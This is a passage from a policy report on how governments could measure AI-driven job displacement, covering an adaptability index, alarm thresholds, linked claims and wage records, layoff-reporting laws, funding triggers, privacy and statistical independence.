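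- how similar their skills are to those needed in other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones
- how densely populated with jobs the places they work are
- the share who are 55 or older, which lowers the score

The index puts each characteristic on a common scale, averages the four with equal weights and ranks the occupations from 0 to 100. Of the 37.1 million workers most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Of the 6.1 million highly exposed workers in the bottom quarter of the ranking, 86 percent are women.

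Insurance claims and policy clerks score 30, just above the cutoff of 25, so the 6.1 million leaves out the claims processor. It includes insurance sales agents, who score 24. An agency should use the whole ranking, because a difference of six places is too small a basis for deciding who gets attention.

Including savings weakens the index as a forecast of earnings losses. Savings help people get through a period without work, but Manning and Aguirre's review finds little evidence that they lead to better-paid jobs. In one study they cite, severance worth two months' pay gave people more time to search but no meaningful gain in wages. Savings are also the characteristic most closely correlated with AI exposure, at 0.59, compared with 0.23 for transferable skills. Part of the reassuring result for highly exposed workers therefore comes from the characteristic that is least useful for predicting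 their later pay. Manning and Aguirre report that the overall pattern holds when they build the index in several other ways.

The evidence for the other characteristics is better. In one study, workers whose skills were 10 points more transferable had earnings losses 1 to 4 percent smaller. Population density was also among the strongest predictors of losses in Sweden.

Nobody has set the index's weights using actual losses. An agency could do so by giving past displaced workers the score of their old occupation and checking whether people from low-scoring occupations lost more. Even then, the index may fail in the case that matters most, when AI hits a cluster of related occupations at once. Brookings warns that its evidence comes mainly from local job losses, and that a worker's own characteristics may matter less in that case. A claims processor's skills may transfer easily to billing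 or payroll work, but that won't help if those jobs are disappearing too.

### Setting an alarm

The agency issues a warning when a predicted loss exceeds a threshold it set in advance. A threshold that is too low causes false alarms, and one that is too high causes late or missed warnings.

Companies also have to make decisions from early results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) used short-run data from Netflix experiments to predict which changes would be beneficial after two months. Of the changes that passed on the short-run prediction, 79 percent also passed on the two-month results. But only 65 percent of the changes that passed on the two-month results had passed on the prediction. Predicting earnings ten years ahead is much harder, so an agency should expect more false positives and more missed cases.

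It can estimate how many by testing the alarm on the past, which is called back-testing:

1. **Define what the alarm should catch.** It should be a large later loss, such as a cohort that goes on to lose more than two years of pay. By Davis and von Wachter's estimates, this would include men displaced when unemployment was 7 percent or higher.
2. **Rebuild the signal as it looked at the time.** Agencies revise their data, and California's tracker warns that late claims can change earlier months. A test on revised figures would make the alarm look better than it was.
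3. **Try several thresholds.** For each one, count the false alarms and measure how long the alarm took to go off in each real downturn.
4. **Put a cost on each error** and choose the threshold with the lowest total.
5. **Test that threshold on a downturn that played no part in choosing it.**

The next table uses invented results for a 30-year period with five downturns. For each month of delay in a downturn, $15 million in help arrives too late.

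| Alarm when the predicted loss rises by | Average delay | False alarms | Total cost if a false alarm costs $20 million | Total cost if a false alarm costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 months | 12 | $465 million | $285 million |
| 2 points | 4 months | 4 | $380 million | $320 million |
| 3 points | 9 months | 1 | $695 million | $680 million |

The best threshold is 2 points if a false alarm would do a lot of harm and 1 point if it would do little. An alarm that only prompts officials to look more closely should therefore have a lower threshold than one that releases money. With the 2-point threshold, five of the nine alarms would have been real.

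Tracking more groups produces more false alarms. Suppose an agency tracks 14 regions and 20 industries, and each has a 1 percent chance each month of crossing its threshold by luck. If the groups move independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁴, or 29 percent every month. Requiring a rise to last three months before raising an alarm would remove most of these, but would also delay real alarms.

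Seasonal patterns can also trigger a warning. In September, highly exposed claims in California rose modestly after seasonal adjustment, but the unadjusted three-month averages fell by 4.4 and 9.1 percent.

California can't yet properly back-test its tracker. The tracker's records start in January 2017, and its trend figures leave out the surge in claims from March 2020 to January 2022, so they include no ordinary recession. The state would need older claims, or claims from another state, to find out how early the tracker would have given a warning.

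Even a long history contains only a few downturns, so a threshold may fit all of them by chance. Recessions also raise layoffs quickly across many occupations, whereas AI could slowly shrink a few occupations while unemployment stays low. The agency should therefore also run the test on past declines in particular occupations, such as those that Goldman Sachs identified in each decade since 1980. An alarm that detects every recession but none of those declines is likely to miss displacement by AI.

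## Choosing what governments should publish and act on

Figures available early enough to give a warning can't measure how much pay displaced workers eventually lose, and the figures that do measure it take years to arrive. A government needs both, so it can use the slow figures to correct the fast ones. The eight indicators below are a workable set. Delays are measured from the event to publication.

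| Indicator | Definition | Data source | Delay | Harm it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims by occupation | New benefit claims each month from workers in highly AI-exposed occupations | State unemployment insurance | About 3 weeks | Sudden job loss | Most unemployed people never claim |
| Job-finding rate | Share of unemployed people from exposed occupations who find work each month | Monthly household survey | About a month | Longer searches | Few respondents, so it needs averaging over a year |
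| Adoption gap | Job losses at employers that use AI, minus those at similar employers that don't | Business survey linked to wage reports | About 9 months | Displacement that AI causes | AI users may take business from rivals, who then cut jobs |
| Two-quarter reemployment | Share of displaced workers with any earnings in the second quarter after the job loss | Claims linked to wage reports | About a year | Long joblessness | Counts a badly paid job as a success |
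| Predicted ten-year loss | Surrogate index from four quarters of earnings, revised after six | Claims linked to wage reports | 18 months, revised at 24 | Lasting loss of pay | Assumes that earlier patterns still hold |
| Full-time recovery | Share of all long-tenured displaced workers in full-time work at their old pay or better, after inflation | Displaced worker survey | 8 to 31 months | Losses among people who never claim | About 1,000 respondents, who forget some job losses |
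| Entry-cohort loss | Earnings shortfall of people who studied exposed subjects, relative to earlier cohorts and other subjects | Education records linked to wage reports | 2 years for the first result, 6 for the fifth-year result | Jobs that employers never offered | Earlier cohorts also had unusual job markets |
| Cumulative loss | Earnings each displaced cohort has lost after 3, 5 and 10 years, as a mean, a median and a severe-loss share | Claims linked to wage reports | 3½, 5½ and 10½ years | Earnings scarring itself | Too late to help the people it describes |

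California already publishes the first of these, and researchers can calculate the job-finding rate and the full-time recovery share from existing surveys. The other five need records that American agencies hold but mostly don't link.

The three indicators built from claims and wage reports should share one definition of a displaced worker. A workable definition is someone who claimed benefits after being laid off from a job they had held for at least three years. Where the records allow, the agency should add people who received severance pay or left in a mass layoff. It should publish each figure for everyone who meets the definition, whatever caused the job loss, and separately for workers from highly exposed occupations.

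The next table follows one invented cohort, people in a single state who lose jobs in exposed occupations in the first quarter of 2027.

| Date | What the agency learns | Same figure for the previous year's cohort |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 6,000 people have claimed benefits | 5,000 |
| Early 2028 | 62% had earnings two quarters after the job loss | 70% |
| Summer 2028 | The predicted ten-year loss is 15% | 11% |
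| Early 2029 | The revised prediction is 17% | 11% |
| Autumn 2030 | The cohort has lost 0.7 years of pay | 0.5 years |

In April 2027 an official knows only that claims have risen 20 percent. By summer 2028 the official can also predict the cohort's earnings loss. If these workers would each have earned $66,300 in the tenth year, the predicted loss in that year is about $60 million, 64 percent more than the previous cohort's $36 million. Officials can then use the 2030 figure to check whether the prediction was roughly right, early enough to change the formula for later cohorts.

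### Linking claims to wage reports

State unemployment agencies already have most of the data required for the linked indicators. Employers send them each worker's name, Social Security number and pay every quarter, and people who claim benefits give the same number along with their last occupation. State unemployment insurance laws cover about 96 percent of the wage and salary labour force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Records Program*.

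A state could match the two files soon after employers report, but it would miss people who take jobs in other states. If 70 of 100 claims processors laid off in Connecticut have new jobs two quarters later, eight of them in New York, Connecticut's records will show 62 percent reemployed. The Census Bureau can find those eight because states send it their wage records, which it combines in its Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme. As Beech explains, those files arrive four to six months late and include the worker's industry but not the occupation. States could publish a provisional figure and replace it when the national file is ready.

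Firms report payments to independent contractors on separate tax forms, which researchers can use only after a year or two. A claims processor who becomes a freelance insurance adjuster would therefore count as earning nothing in the predicted ten-year loss, but the three-year cumulative loss could include his income.

Closing the adoption gap requires a different link, between firms' AI use and their employment records. The Census Bureau publishes a survey every two weeks in which firms say whether they use AI, and it also holds files showing whom those firms employ, but Beech notes that nobody has connected the two. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center think tank, urged a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 to link business surveys to hiring and wages. The survey would also need a better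 question, because a yes-or-no answer puts an insurer whose staff draft emails with a chatbot in the same group as one whose software settles claims.

### Job titles and hours on wage reports

Unemployment insurance claims show occupation only for people who file them. To learn the occupation of everyone who leaves a job, or of the comparison workers who stay, a state has to ask employers. Wage reports that include such details are called enhanced wage records.

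Alaska has collected occupation and location since the 1980s, originally to train residents for better-paid oil and gas jobs. South Carolina requires occupation codes and hours, and Virginia has passed a law adding job titles and pay rates, according to the Education Commission of the States' *Education and Workforce Benefits of Enhanced Wage Records*. The conservative America First Policy Institute has also proposed a model state bill, the *Modernizing Employment Data Act* (2026), which would add occupation, hours, work location and whether the job is full-time, part-time or seasonal.

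Counts of states that collect this information can overstate their progress. Strada (2023), an education foundation, counted 21 states and the District of Columbia that collected at least some of it. For *The case for enhanced wage records*, Evermore and Raderman (2026) heard from officials in 16 states on Strada's list, and officials in six of them said their collection was limited or didn't exist.

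Employers also fill in the new fields inaccurately. Some list every employee under one occupation. If an insurer listed all 2,000 of its staff as claims processors, a layoff of 100 security guards would look like AI displacement. Others list everyone at headquarters, so a layoff at an Ohio call centre would be recorded wherever the company has its head office.

Evermore and Raderman suggest asking employers for job titles and letting software assign the codes, since employers know their own titles better than the federal classification. A state could also flag any large employer that reports a single occupation and phone its payroll department. That takes staff, and inflation-adjusted federal funding for state unemployment agencies has fallen by a third since the mid-2000s.

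Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data. The feds could, too* reports that states can't always make the extra fields mandatory if they pay for them with federal administrative grants. It recommends stable funding and common federal standards. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, some states collect official occupation codes and others collect job titles. Without common standards, a national indicator would have to combine these incompatible answers.

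For an AI indicator, occupation is the most important new field to collect, followed by hours, so a state that can add only one should ask for job titles.

### The mass-layoff count that ended in 2013

The federal government used to do part of this work. Under the Mass Layoff Statistics programme, state agencies watched for employers whose workers had filed at least 50 new benefit claims within five weeks. If the layoff lasted more than 30 days, officials asked the employer the reason for it and whether it expected to recall anyone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics ended the programme in 2013 to meet across-the-board budget cuts.

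Its threshold would catch some AI layoffs that the mass-layoff rule misses, such as the large insurer that closes its claims department of 150. If between 37 and 58 percent of those workers file unemployment claims, as in the survey and the California evidence on claiming, the state receives between 56 and 87 claims. The threshold would still miss a call centre that cuts 100 people over a year, because the claims would not all arrive within five weeks.

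Reviving the programme would be worthwhile only if it were linked to wage records, since the old version counted workers but did not track them afterwards. The government could drop the question about causes and spend the money on tracking claimants' pay instead. Employers' answers to that question would be as unreliable as their public announcements.

### What a linked survey would add

The displaced worker survey reaches people who never claim benefits. Linking it to wage records, which researchers have already done for California, would let an agency measure how far off its claims-based indicators are.

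For example, suppose that 45 percent of the roughly 1,000 long-tenured respondents in a survey round had claimed benefits, and that claimants lost 30 percent of their earnings in the first year while the others lost 15 percent. An indicator based only on claims would show a 30 percent loss, but the true average is about 22 percent. With data on both groups' losses, the agency could reweight its quarterly figures until the next survey. The margin of error on the 45 percent would be about 3 points, which is precise enough for this purpose but not for separate corrections by occupation.

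### Countries that already link their records

The Nordic countries give every resident a personal identity number that employers, schools and tax offices use, so their statistical agencies can join records on jobs, pay, education and benefits. The Danish study of chatbot users drew on monthly tax records that included hours and occupation. An American researcher would have had to combine several sources and, in most states, would still have lacked data on occupation.

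Canada keeps better records of why jobs end. When a worker stops earning, employers there file a form with a code that separates a shortage of work from a quit or a dismissal, and Statistics Canada links those forms to tax data. If American wage reports carried such a code, researchers would rely much less on the mass-layoff rule. The code would not show whether AI caused the shortage of work.

British employers report pay to the tax authority on or before each payday, so the government can publish monthly figures on employees and their pay within weeks. The reports do not include workers' occupations, so faster filing alone would not be enough for an AI indicator.

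The United States has a usable identifier in the Social Security number, but it lacks a common set of fields and an agency with the authority and budget to join the records.

### Reporting laws and bills

Most lawmakers have instead started by asking employers whether AI caused their layoffs. The table shows the status of the main measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it requires or would require | Status |
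|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff-notice question | Employers say whether a mass layoff is related to AI | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Layoff notices address any link to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Notices disclose layoffs caused by AI, and the state publishes a quarterly summary | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
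| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Larger employers report AI's effect on jobs and hours every year | Passed the legislature, still unsigned in late August 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Major companies and federal agencies tell the Labor Department about layoffs and unfilled positions due to AI | Introduced in the Senate in November 2025 and the House in June 2026 |
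| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (federal) | New survey questions, a research hub and disclosure of AI's part in mass layoffs | Introduced in December 2025, Senate subcommittee hearing in July 2026 |

New York's question has been on the form for more than a year, and no employer has cited AI, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Underreporting is a likelier explanation than an absence of large AI layoffs in the state, since employers attributed about a fifth of the job cuts they announced nationally in 2026 to AI. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

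California's law will probably produce more information, because the state must also study AI's impact on hiring. But the new disclosures apply only to layoffs that already required a notice, so the quarterly summary will leave out small layoffs. SB 951 doesn't change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* from the employment law firm Littler.

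The unsigned New York bill would go further than the other state measures. It would require publicly traded corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees to report how many people they had displaced because of AI and how many hours they had cut, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). They would also report positions they had left empty because of AI, which layoff notices don't include. The insurer that stops hiring trainees could therefore appear in the figures, as it could under the federal Clarity Act, which also covers such positions. The numbers would still depend on employers' judgement of what AI caused.

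The federal *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee after its introduction. Its sponsors, Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, want a public report on the jobs lost (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). Neither this bill nor the PREPARE Act has become law.

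A count from any of these laws would be useful for identifying employers to investigate. A researcher could look up the workers in wage records and follow their pay, as California's researchers checked claims at six employers that had publicly blamed AI. A government should not publish the count as a measure of AI displacement or take reassurance from a count of zero, like New York's.

### Plans for a federal research hub

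The Labor Department has promised an AI Workforce Research Hub that would combine public and private data. In April 2026 the department's chief innovation officer expected to open the hub in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). In August, Beech still described it as a plan. The department has meanwhile signed data-sharing agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to launch a survey of the public's use of AI in January 2027.

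The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) recommends that the hub do four things:

- obtain anonymised usage data from AI developers
- obtain employment, pay and hiring data from payroll and recruitment companies such as ADP and LinkedIn
- add questions on AI use to the monthly household survey and on AI spending to a business survey
- appoint a voluntary committee of economists to analyse the data and publish regular forecasts

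The payroll data are the most promising of these because they arrive quickly and include occupation. But a payroll company's records for a worker stop when the worker moves to an employer that isn't a client, so the data are poorly suited to measuring what happens after displacement. The foundation's plan would help show where AI is spreading and whether hiring is falling there, but a hub that stopped at those four steps could not measure any displaced worker's five-year earnings loss.

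Beech's brief is the first of three from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank. It identifies gaps in federal data and leaves detailed recommendations to the next two. Her diagnosis supports linking surveys and wage records that the government already has. That should come before the deals with technology companies, which have an interest in what the data show and could stop supplying them, while employers must file wage reports by law.

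### Tying money to an indicator

Congress can write a rule that starts help without a new vote when an indicator crosses a threshold. In October 2026 Senate Democrats proposed one as a safeguard against AI job losses. Under their bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks, instead of the usual maximum of 26, once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

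An 8.5 percent unemployment threshold might work in a deep recession, but AI displacement could do great harm without reaching it. If the threshold applies to the national rate, that rate would have to rise 4.5 points from its November level, adding about 7.7 million unemployed people. If all of them came from the most exposed quarter of the labour force, that group's unemployment rate would rise from about 3 to 21 percent. Doubling the group's rate to 6 percent, a white-collar equivalent of the 2007–2009 recession, would raise the national rate only from 4.0 to about 4.8 percent.

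Rules for AI displacement should therefore use figures for a group of occupations or a region. Each kind of help needs an indicator that suits it. The thresholds here are illustrations, and an agency would have to test them on past downturns.

| Signal | Example of a rule | What it releases |
|---|---|---|
| Claims by occupation | 20% above last year for three months | Advisers and job-search help |
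| Claimants still on benefits after 20 weeks | 5 points above normal | Longer benefits |
| Predicted ten-year loss | 3 points above earlier cohorts | Retraining money or wage insurance |

The second row uses an extra figure from the claims files, the number of people still claiming after 20 weeks, because it is ready just before their benefits run out. Two-quarter reemployment comes out too late, about a year after the job loss, when a worker with 26 weeks of benefits has been without them for months.

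Wage insurance helps people who have taken a worse job, which longer unemployment benefits don't do. It pays part of the gap between their old and new pay for a limited time. If it covered half the gap, a claims processor who went from $60,000 to $50,000 would receive $5,000 a year, and covering 3,000 such workers for two years would cost $30 million. The predicted loss takes 18 months to calculate, so the law should make payments available to the cohort that triggered them as well as to the next cohort.

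### Gaming and revisions

People will try to influence a figure once money depends on it. Workers in California report their own last occupation when they claim unemployment benefits, so longer benefits for occupations exposed to AI would give a stock clerk a reason to call himself an inventory analyst. If employers' wage reports included job titles, officials could catch most such changes by checking claims against reports filed before the layoff.

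Some employers already discourage unemployment insurance claims to keep their taxes down. A trigger based on regional claims would react late if many did this, which is another reason to check claims against wage reports. A levy on AI layoffs would tempt employers to cite another cause. Applying the levy to all layoffs of long-tenured workers would remove that incentive, but it would also charge employers whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI.

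States might game a federal trigger too. If the federal government paid for longer benefits, a state could gain by classifying more occupations as exposed. The federal government should choose the exposure scores and keep them unchanged for several years.

Revisions create a fairness problem. Suppose help begins when claims rise by 20 percent, and the first published figure shows a rise of 21 percent. If late data cut that to 18 percent, the government must either keep paying without a qualifying figure or withdraw help that people had counted on. The simplest solution is for the law to use the first published figure and never reclaim money. Help should also stop at a lower level than it starts, perhaps when the rise falls below 10 percent, so that small movements around 20 don't switch it on and off.

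When revisions usually go in one direction, the agency can adjust for them. For example, if late claims typically add 3 percent to the first count, the agency should add 3 percent before comparing the count with the threshold.

### Privacy

Linked records could reveal a person's pay, job loss and schooling to anyone who gained access to them. Removing names isn't enough to prevent this. A Maryland law (Maryland General Assembly, 2026) treats unemployment insurance information as confidential if someone could foreseeably combine it with public information to identify a worker or an employer. For example, if a newspaper has reported that a county's only insurer laid off 12 people, publishing the average earnings of "former insurance workers" in that county would reveal a good deal about those 12 people's pay.

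To protect confidentiality, agencies withhold figures for small groups and for groups dominated by one employer. Detailed tables soon produce such groups. A state with 20,000 displaced workers a quarter that split them by 14 regions, 20 industries and four age groups would have 1,120 cells averaging 18 people each. It would do better to publish separate tables by region, industry and age, and to combine several quarters when it needs more detail.

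Researchers need individual records, but they can work on them inside a secure facility and take out only checked results. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) includes reforms to give researchers secure access to individual records, under rules based on the federal Privacy Act.

### Independence

In the summer of 2025, President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her without evidence of rigging the data. Axios reports that economists across the political spectrum warned about the damage to confidence in the Bureau. The Senate confirmed her successor, Brett Matsumoto, a longtime economist at the Bureau, in August 2026. Response rates to the Bureau's surveys have fallen sharply, which makes its figures less precise and easier to attack.

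An indicator that released billions of dollars would attract more pressure from officials who wanted to deny that AI was eliminating jobs or who wanted the money released. The law should therefore set out the formula, the data sources and a publication calendar. The statistical agency should announce changes in method a year ahead and calculate the indicator both ways in the meantime. A different department should pay out the money. Letting an outside group, such as the foundation's proposed committee, rerun the calculation on the same records would also help.

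An indicator needs secure funding as much as legal protection. The Bureau ended the mass-layoff figures because it had no money to continue them, not because anyone interfered. A ten-year indicator that depends on ten separate appropriations may be cancelled before it produces its first full result, so Congress should fund the linking for at least a decade.

### Whether better data would delay help

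Critics can fairly say that measurement lets politicians put off decisions. Senators can agree on a reporting bill much more easily than on who should pay for retraining. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, found that the six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 focused on data collection and training. Several of these bills depend on attributing layoffs to AI, and the brief questions whether anyone can do this reliably. A government that waited for reliable attribution before acting might therefore wait indefinitely.

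Waiting for the slowest indicator would be worse. Employers displace about 1.1 million long-tenured workers a year, so at that rate about 11 million would lose their jobs before governments had the first ten-year earnings figures for workers displaced now.

GovAI also describes the opposite risk, that overreacting to fears of job loss could waste money. That risk is small for help that people need whatever the cause of their layoff. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI "is no excuse" for failing to assist workers today. For instance, broader eligibility for unemployment insurance would help both a claims processor displaced by software and a machinist whose factory moved abroad, and governments could expand it without first estimating AI's share of layoffs.

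Estimates matter more for expensive measures aimed at AI, such as a levy on companies that use it or a retraining programme for one occupation. Even these can start small and expand if the predicted losses grow. Passing the trigger and the data requirements in the same law would prevent governments from collecting data instead of helping workers, because crossing the threshold would release the money automatically.

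Collecting the data early also prevents a gap that more money can't fill later. Researchers can calculate a 2027 cohort's earnings losses in 2032 because the wage reports will still exist. But if employers don't report job titles in 2027, nobody will be able to recover them reliably five years later, and the agency won't know which occupations the losses came from.
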